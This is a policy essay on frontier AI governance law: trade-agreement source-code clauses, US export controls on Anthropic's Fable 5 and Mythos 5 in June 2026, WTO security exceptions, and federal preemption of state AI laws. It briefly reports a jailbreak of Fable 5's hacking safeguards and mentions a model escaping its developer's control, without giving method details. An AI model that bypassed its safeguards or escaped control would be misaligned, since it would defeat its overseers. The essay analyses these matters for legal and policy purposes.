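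TRIPS doesn't generally forbid regulators from looking at trade secrets. Article 39 targets people who obtain or use them dishonestly, and its special rule on data that companies must submit for government approval covers only certain medicines and farm chemicals. Irion therefore sees the source-code clause as a new right on top of copyright and trade-secret law, and would have preferred governments to deal with the subject inside TRIPS. She is right that the clause adds something, because it can stop officials from receiving the code, while trade-secret law mainly controls what they do with it afterward.

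A law that gives officials access to trade secrets also needs rules to keep them confidential. Under the USMCA, giving code to a regulator doesn't harm its status as a trade secret. In the EU, outside experts must maintain approved security measures, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who doesn't. The Commission must also consider whether the expert had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. If the Commission moves to fine a company, that company's staff can see only redacted versions of other firms' confidential documents. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions but may not share them.

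Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can require an auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The developer can also impose security rules on a verifier, but these must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The distinction is sensible because a verifier has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough and may need to run its own tests.

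The published version of a verifier's report may omit secrets, security details and personal information only as far as reasonably necessary. If federal or participating state officials think a developer has redacted too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days and decide whether it complies. The bill has no provision for what happens after that decision, so a developer that loses could claim that nothing requires it to restore the missing text. One extra sentence in the bill would fix this. The audit report has no such review process.

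The bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, so a competitor can't use the Act to get them from the government. That exemption does not cover the unredacted documents that developers submit under the bill's transparency rules. The government would have to withhold those under the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which is fairly strong but leaves room for lawsuits. Congress could extend the bill's exemption to these documents.

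### Should trade agreements contain these clauses?

Governments began adding the clauses in response to complaints that some countries, especially China, made foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. A company has good reason to worry if it must show its code to an official with close ties to a local competitor. Companies also have good reason to worry about sharing weights, because each additional copy could be stolen.

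CCIA (2025), an association of large technology companies, argues that the USMCA's digital rules have lasted and are flexible enough for regulators to respond to new technology. It sees growing consensus in the fact that other countries have since copied the rules, including the one on source code, in agreements among themselves. The copying is reasonable evidence that many governments find the source code clause acceptable, but few of them had tried to inspect a frontier model when they signed. The consensus also has gaps. Irion notes that the large Asia-Pacific trade agreement of 2020 has no such clause, that the United States withdrew its support for one in WTO talks in 2023, and that the WTO negotiators left it out of the text they published in 2024.

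Critics accept that exceptions exist but doubt they are wide enough. EDRi (2025), a network of European digital rights groups, counts the clauses in the EU's digital trade agreements among the barriers to overseeing software. India and the EU released the text of their trade agreement in February 2026. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* argues that the agreement's exceptions are mostly reactive, so Indian regulators may be unable to audit an algorithm before it causes harm.

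*AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, warns against fixing limits on regulators' access in treaties now, because nobody can yet tell what an effective audit of a complex AI system looks like or how much developers will have to disclose. It recommends revising or removing the provisions that set these limits.

Revision seems better than removal, because removal would also end the protection against governments that want the technology for themselves. Negotiators could keep the ban on forced transfers and widen the exception to cover planned safety examinations and independent experts who work for a regulator. They should also state whether weights are covered. Leaving weights unmentioned helps regulators now, but it gives developers little protection against a government that wants to copy a model.

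The USMCA offered an early chance to do this. The three governments had to decide in a July 2026 review whether to extend the agreement beyond 2036. If any of them declines, they must meet every year until they all agree or the agreement expires. That month, the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, was already describing "annual-review negotiations", which implies that the governments had not agreed on an extension. ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text. The tracker lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change, but not one that a government had formally proposed. No official text seems to have changed the chapter since then, so Article 19.16 still applies as written.

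## Can a government stop a model from being exported?

Source-code clauses limit what a foreign government can take from a developer, while export controls restrict what the developer itself may hand over or sell. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to bar foreigners everywhere from accessing two frontier models, although the agency that runs the controls had told companies for years that using software over the internet is not an export.

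### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers American export controls on civilian technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Almost anything located in the United States is subject to the regulations, but most goods can go to most places without a licence. An exporter needs one only for certain combinations of item, destination, customer and use.

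BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for specified items. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers, and that a public rule often follows.

A Californian developer that copies its weights to a server in Singapore exports them. Sending the copy on to Malaysia would be a "reexport", and giving it to another firm in Singapore would be an "in-country transfer". If the developer shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to Canada, even if the technology never leaves San Francisco.

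Export controls are hard to apply when a customer in Toronto queries a model in Texas through an API, because only the answer crosses the border. The answer could be an export if it contains controlled technology, such as the design of a missile guidance system, but a translated menu is not. To control every answer, the government has to treat access to the model as a transfer of the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

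These controls mostly don't cover open weights, because the regulations exclude most software and technology that anybody can obtain without restriction. A developer may therefore need a licence to let a foreign engineer work with a closed model, but not to publish the model's weights. Congress could change this, but a ban on publication would raise free-speech objections. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights might get less protection, since people don't use them to explain ideas.

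### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the control list, under entry 4E091. A developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights to any country if the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally have received them without a licence. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18.

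The rule exempted open weights, and also closed weights if a more powerful open model existed, because a control on a weaker model achieves little when a foreign buyer can download a stronger one. The American controls would therefore have loosened each time a Chinese laboratory released a more powerful open model. The rule did not treat remote access as an export of the weights, so a developer could have kept selling API access abroad.

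Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it. It seems never to have published a formal repeal. At the end of June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still referred to a non-enforcement policy. The entry on weights thus remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and a developer that sent closed weights to a foreign customer was relying on a policy that officials could reverse.

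### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable was the public version, with safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected users. According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

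On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement included deemed exports and covered foreign nationals everywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

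Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was American, so it switched both models off for everyone. Sorting users by nationality takes more than checking the name on an account. Greenberg Traurig points out that a customer's foreign staff may use the model through internal tools, some of which send requests automatically.

Anthropic and the department negotiated for two weeks, while more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban hampered defensive work. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and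 releases". Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who its approved users were, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring Fable the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the withdrawal letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The government thus used a temporary control on two models to obtain promises about later ones. Commerce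 reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In the first letter, US officials raised the concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models, according to the Reuters account in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details.

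In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

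Kessler also referred to a 2 June executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. He made the process less voluntary by saying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. It added that no developer can currently promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and argued that if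 one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the industry could hardly release any new models.

Anthropic had an interest in getting its models back, and outsiders can't check the demonstration. Even so, Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong objection to this measure. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, blocking Fable did little to keep that ability from a foreign intelligence service. The government could answer that a better-funded attacker might use a similar jailbreak to reach everything Mythos can do. The evidence for that would be in the government's evaluation, which it does not appear to have published.

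Four House members, including Obernolte and Franklin of the FRONTIER Act, asked the Commerce Department on 18 June whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Just Security mentions speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. A private letter without published reasons does not dispel that suspicion. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

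### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It mentions informing a person that a licence is necessary, which helps the government. But it concerns technologies the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler told his committee that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need formal sign-off from other departments. That may be the usual practice, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could skip a step that this statute requires.

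The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the provision against all foreigners, regardless of their country or purpose. The government could argue that a hostile intelligence service can open an account anywhere under a false name. That would support some controls outside those countries, but it is a poor reason to bar a Canadian engineer who works for Anthropic.

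Both provisions also apply only if there is an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 which, according to Mayer Brown's summary, hold that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and companies had widely relied on them.

An agency can change its position, and a model that writes working attack code differs greatly from the cloud software of 2009. But a court would expect the agency to acknowledge the change, and in Mayer Brown's reading, the letter appears to be written as if BIS already had the power. The firm also notes that the statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter doesn't identify that other item. The government might have a stronger argument if it called the weights software,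 but the weights of a model on an American server have not left the country.

Congress has considered giving BIS the missing power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Supporters such as FDD Action are mainly concerned about foreign adversaries using the cloud to reach advanced chips they can't buy (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). But the wording covers any item subject to the Act, so it could also cover a model.

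The bill would require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access. A letter to one company is not a regulation, so another letter like the one in June might not trigger that duty. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the bill is in the Senate Banking Committee, and FDD Action was still campaigning for it in late June.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as further evidence that BIS currently lacks the power. The inference is reasonable but fairly weak as a legal argument, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes put into statute a power that an agency already has. The three advisory opinions are better evidence.

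Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued in its complaint that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. This was probably its best argument, because the Act exempts BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review of whether an agency acted reasonably.

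No judge ruled on it. Legion dropped its claims after the controls ended, Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). Anthropic had not joined the case. A developer that is negotiating daily with a department for permission to sell its main product has a strong reason not to sue that department. A customer is freer to sue, but few lawsuits finish in 18 days. Because there is no judgment against it, Commerce could send a similar letter at any time.

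### An emergency power with rules

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act six weeks after the June letter. Section 8 of the bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
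2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. Within 30 days of the request, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary has to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The final order lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts.
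5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

| | Letter of 12 June | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Until BIS sends another letter | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
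| Hearing | None | Decision within 30 days of a request |
| Publication | Private | Final orders published, with redactions |
| Ordinary court review | Excluded by the export statute | Final orders only |

The Secretary could also issue an emergency order much narrower than the June letter, limited to particular users, uses or channels, or to the time a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer can't avoid it by renaming a copy. The civil penalty is up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can carry up to ten years in prison.

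Judicial review is the weakest part. No court could review a provisional order before a final order follows, except on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order ends without a final order, a judge may never examine it. Under section 8, a shutdown as long as the 18-day one in June could end before the Secretary had to decide anything at a hearing. Congress could let the developer go to court after a set period, such as 14 days, and still leave the order in force while the judge considers it.

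The bill also defines "imminent catastrophic risk" loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so on a literal reading a model qualifies as soon as that risk exists, even if nobody expects an attack for years. A court might rely on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" instead, but the definition should require that the harm itself is likely to occur soon.

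The test is demanding in other respects. The harm must still reach the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, and help with a weapon counts only if it isn't publicly available. The point Anthropic made about GPT-5.5 in a press statement in June could be a legal defence at a hearing under section 8.

### Would the exclusivity clause stop another letter?

Only section 8 would allow any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A restriction that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

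The clause would stop a letter saying that a model might soon help someone destroy a power grid, but probably not the letter Lutnick actually sent, which gave a different ground. Commerce could repeat its passage about foreign military intelligence, leave out any mention of catastrophe, and argue that section 8 doesn't apply.

The developer would ask the court to look for the real reason for the restriction. The words "in substantial part" would help the developer, since officials would fear a foreign intelligence service with a hacking model largely because of the attacks it might carry out. But this is hard to prove if officials give few reasons. Some of the danger is also ordinary espionage, which can do great harm to a country without killing anyone or destroying property.

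The clause even gives officials a reason to prefer the export route, where they need no hearing and face no expiry date. It doesn't cover risks below the catastrophic level, so the government could have more freedom to act against a smaller danger than a larger one. Because only the developer can sue, the clause would not help a customer like Legion.

Congress could close most of this gap by looking at a letter's effect as well as its stated ground:

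> If a developer cannot reasonably separate the users covered by an export licence requirement from other users of a frontier model, the requirement lapses for remote access after 14 days, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order under this section.

Ordinary controls on sending weights to named countries or customers would continue. A developer that could check nationality but found it inconvenient would not benefit. The government could no longer keep a model offline indefinitely over a danger short of catastrophe, and some officials would consider that too much to give up.

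### Export rules elsewhere

The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists cover computers, encryption and some hacking tools, but have no entry for the weights of a general-purpose model. The closest entry covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. A frontier model may be very good at writing such programs, but its developer designed it for general use rather than specially for that purpose. A version fine-tuned for breaking into networks would fit the entry better.

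A new entry would be hard to agree on because the members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. It would not bind China, which is not a member, and it would miss open weights unless the members also changed the lists' exemption for software in the public domain. Since 2024 several members have adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment without waiting for the group, and they could do the same for closed weights.

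The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 takes its list largely from Wassenaar and similar arrangements, so it doesn't name frontier weights either. Its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. If weights were on the list, a French developer that let a customer in Brazil download them would need an authorisation. It's less clear whether API access would count as an export, because the customer uses the model without obtaining the weights.

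National authorities in the EU can also control an unlisted item by informing the exporter that it may be intended for certain uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. This power resembles an is-informed letter, but it covers only uses the regulation names. France could use it to stop a shipment of weights to a Russian weapons laboratory. For a wider ban, a member state would need to use a separate power to control unlisted items for public security. The Commission can't issue such a ban. When the American letter became public, the Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

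China controls exports through two sets of rules. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items, and applies when a Chinese company or citizen supplies a controlled item to a foreigner, much like a rule on deemed exports. A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology and several kinds of AI to the catalogue, including some for speech and interactive interfaces.

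Those entries might cover parts of a frontier model, but they don't name general-purpose weights, and developers such as DeepSeek have published theirs. The government could add weights to the catalogue without passing a new law. It would then have to decide whether to stop Chinese companies from giving their models away, which has been one of their main ways of winning users abroad.

### What the WTO allows

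Article XI of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, generally forbids bans, quotas and restrictive licences on exports. China lost WTO cases over its export limits on raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths in 2014. A licence requirement for exporting model weights on a hard drive would fall under this article, and one for downloads might, depending on how WTO members classify downloads.

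Remote access falls instead under the services agreement, GATS, which mostly protects foreign suppliers who want to enter a market. It does little to stop a government from forbidding its own companies to serve foreigners. Canada could therefore complain more easily about a blocked shipment of hard drives than about a blocked API, even though Canadian customers depend far more on the API.

The GATT also requires export rules to treat other members equally. The Diffusion Rule would have been hard to reconcile with this, since a German company could have received weights without a licence and a Polish one could not. The June letter treated all foreign countries alike because it restricted every one of them.

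A government can still rely on the security exceptions in both agreements. They let it take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. The most relevant here are when supplies go directly or indirectly to a military establishment, and when there is a "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether the exceptions apply.

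A WTO panel rejected that view in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). After the conflict with Ukraine began in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and other countries, and Ukraine complained. The panel first decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as, broadly, armed conflict, acute tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and held that ordinary political or economic disputes don't qualify.

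The panel let Russia define its own essential security interests, but only in good faith. A government has to explain those interests more precisely the further its situation is from war. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect them. Beyond that, the government judges what is necessary. Russia won because the conflict was an obvious emergency and the transit limits were plausibly related to it.

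In 2022, other panels took a similar approach and ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its origin-labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. They found no emergency serious enough to justify either measure. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, and maintained that the WTO cannot review its security decisions.

Under this case law, a ban on sending weights to a Chinese military laboratory is easy to defend, because it concerns supplies to a military establishment and the government doesn't have to show an emergency. A ban on exports to all of China is harder to defend, and the Hong Kong ruling shows that serious political tension may not be enough. For a worldwide ban, the United States would have to explain how cutting off a Canadian programmer protects it from Chinese or Russian spies. It could say it had no quick way to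 find false accounts, which might be plausible for a few weeks, but less so after the developer has had time to build identity checks.

The security exceptions are poorly suited to accidents. If a government blocks exports because a model might escape its developer's control, there is no military customer and perhaps no crisis between states. The government would then have to rely on the general exceptions, which have a stricter necessity test. Officials will be tempted to describe a safety problem as a security one, because the panel in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* left necessity mostly to the government's judgment. A statute can discourage this by requiring a separate written finding for each danger, with the evidence for it and the countries or customers it comes from.

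## Can a state within a federation write its own frontier AI law?

So far, the binding frontier AI safety laws in the United States are state laws, written by California, New York and Illinois for companies that do business worldwide. No American state is a member of the WTO, so if Canada thinks that California's law breaks a trade agreement, it has to complain to the federal government.

### Washington answers for California

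A treaty normally binds a country's whole territory, and a government can't excuse a breach by pointing to its own constitution. GATS covers measures by "regional or local governments" and requires each WTO member to take whatever reasonable steps it can to make them comply. The TBT Agreement has a similar rule, and it also makes the central government responsible for notifying the WTO of its states' technical regulations. If California's SB 53 contained a technical regulation that significantly affected trade, the federal government would have to notify the WTO, even if the White House opposed the law.

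Foreign governments have challenged state measures. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled for India against renewable-energy incentives in eight American states, because the incentives favoured locally made equipment. The United States appealed, and the two governments settled in 2023. A state that exempted its own start-ups from a frontier AI law would risk a similar complaint.

A foreign company can't challenge a state law under the USMCA in an American court. The agreement's implementing statute, as published on govinfo, allows a court to declare a state law invalid for breaching the agreement only "in an action brought by the United States" for that purpose. The next subsection, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *19 USC 4512*, denies everyone else both a claim and a defence under the agreement. If California required a Toronto developer to hand over source code before selling its model there, the developer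 could not cite the USMCA's source-code clause, even if California sued it for refusing. It could only ask the Canadian government to complain and hope that the US government then sued California.

The statute for the WTO agreements gives states further protection. According to the text on govinfo, if the federal government sues a state, it has the burden of proof, and the court may not treat a WTO panel's report as binding or defer to it. The federal government seems never to have used either power. An administration that dislikes state AI laws has an unusual reason to sue, but it would have to argue publicly that its own country was breaking a trade agreement.

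Other federations divide authority differently. Canada's federal government can sign a treaty on any subject, but since a 1937 constitutional ruling it has needed the provinces to pass any laws the treaty requires in provincial areas. The EU is not a federation but has a similar problem, which it addressed in the AI Act. According to Recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act authorises them to.

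### What the pork case changed

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against other states' businesses. Companies long argued that courts should also strike down a law that controls conduct outside the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), pork producers made this argument against a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost of complying. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects outside the state.

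The producers also relied on an older balancing test, under which a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost that argument five to four, but six justices would keep some form of the test, so a company can still rely on it.

After *Ross*, California can probably require a safety framework for a model that a company trains in Texas and sells to Californians. The duty treats local and outside developers alike, and most of the companies it burdens are Californian. California's case is weaker if the Texas company sells nothing in California and has no staff there, because the Court in *Ross* distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. California could avoid this objection by limiting SB 53 to developers that train a frontier model in the state or offer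 one to people there.

The present burden looks modest under the balancing test, because a developer can use much the same framework in every state and meet every reporting deadline by keeping to the shortest. A stronger challenge would need two states with incompatible requirements, such as one that required a company to publish test results and another that required it to keep them secret.

However, the law's benefit has to be local, and a catastrophe might happen anywhere. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a finding that "collective safety" depends partly on developers taking due care. A drafter who expects a lawsuit should also describe how a catastrophe could harm the state's own hospitals, power supply and residents.

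### Foreign commerce and foreign policy

Courts are stricter when a state burdens foreign trade. In *Japan Line v County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers, which Japan already taxed. The Court asked whether the tax risked double taxation and whether it stopped the federal government from speaking "with one voice" on foreign trade.

The Court later made it much easier for states to get past the second question, which might otherwise defeat a state AI law that covers a Canadian developer. In *Barclays Bank v Franchise Tax Board* (1994), it upheld California's method of taxing multinationals, although Britain had threatened retaliation and several administrations had objected. Congress had considered bills to forbid the method but passed none, and the Court refused to treat statements by the executive as a substitute for a statute.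 Both cases concerned taxes, so it is less certain how they apply to safety duties. But Congress has likewise considered bills against state AI laws without passing one, which should help California.

A separate doctrine stops states from interfering with foreign policy. Massachusetts once refused to buy from companies that did business in Burma, and the EU and Japan complained to the WTO. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law in *Crosby v National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) because Congress had passed its own, more flexible sanctions.

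*American Insurance Association v Garamendi* (2003) is closer to frontier AI because it concerned disclosure. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors with unpaid claims. The president's agreements with Germany and other countries favoured voluntary settlement. The Court struck down the California law by five votes to four because it conflicted with that policy.

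No comparable agreement governs what frontier developers must disclose. If the president promised Japan that Japanese developers would need to file only a federal report, a developer could cite *Garamendi* to challenge a state law requiring another. A domestic preference for light regulation isn't enough to support such a challenge, since it isn't a policy towards any foreign country. A California law that applied only to Chinese models would be much more vulnerable than one with a compute threshold that applied regardless of a model's country of origin.

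### Pressure without a statute

The first serious attempt at federal preemption was a clause in the 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, whether the law was new or existing and whatever its aim (Hung, 2026). The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband programme money that is not needed to build networks. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC),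 objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order itself does not invalidate any state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and under the cases above it would struggle to do so with SB 53.

The federal government may not need to win in court to stop a state AI law. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered uses such as hiring, and Colorado replaced it with a milder law before any court ruled. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier safety bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.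 In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC disputes the commission's power to displace state law.

No court appears to have decided whether a state may regulate frontier developers in this way.

### What would Section 9 displace?

Congress can displace state law if it chooses to, so the dispute there is about wording.

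| Proposal | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years |
| Blackburn's draft | Laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas |
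| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one |

Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* reports that Blackburn's draft would leave generally applicable law in place. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting, and it has no end date. It also leaves in place general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on what state governments buy.

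The word "new" causes the most trouble because the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill never defines it. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal Act passes, in which case SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would all survive. It could also mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, so a state could keep rules that duplicate them. If the clause displaces all three, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan intended in July, "new" adds nothing. A court would start with the text rather than a sponsor's intention. Congress could delete the word or replace it with a cut-off date.

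The clause could also leave gaps in incident reporting. Its incident-reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier model. If thieves stole a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the federal Act wouldn't require a report, and the clause might prevent a state from requiring one. A judge could use the word "frontier" in the area's title to narrow it, but putting the word in the definition would be safer.

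However, Section 9 does not clearly stop a state from imposing stricter duties of other kinds. The RAISE Act's original ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model was not a disclosure, audit or reporting duty, so New York could try to restore it, even though Section 9 would stop the state from adding a new reporting form. Developers would reply that such a ban obstructs the federal scheme, and courts sometimes strike down state laws on that ground without an express preemption clause. Blackburn's wording more directly covers a release ban, which is plainly about managing catastrophic risk.

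The bill lets a state attorney general who opts in sue a very large developer for breaking the verification rules. But if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a strong state case.

### One rule or several?

Obernolte and Trahan wrote in June that risks from AI "don't stop at state lines", according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. This is the best argument for a federal rule. A catastrophe could hurt people in every state, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and diplomats that California lacks.

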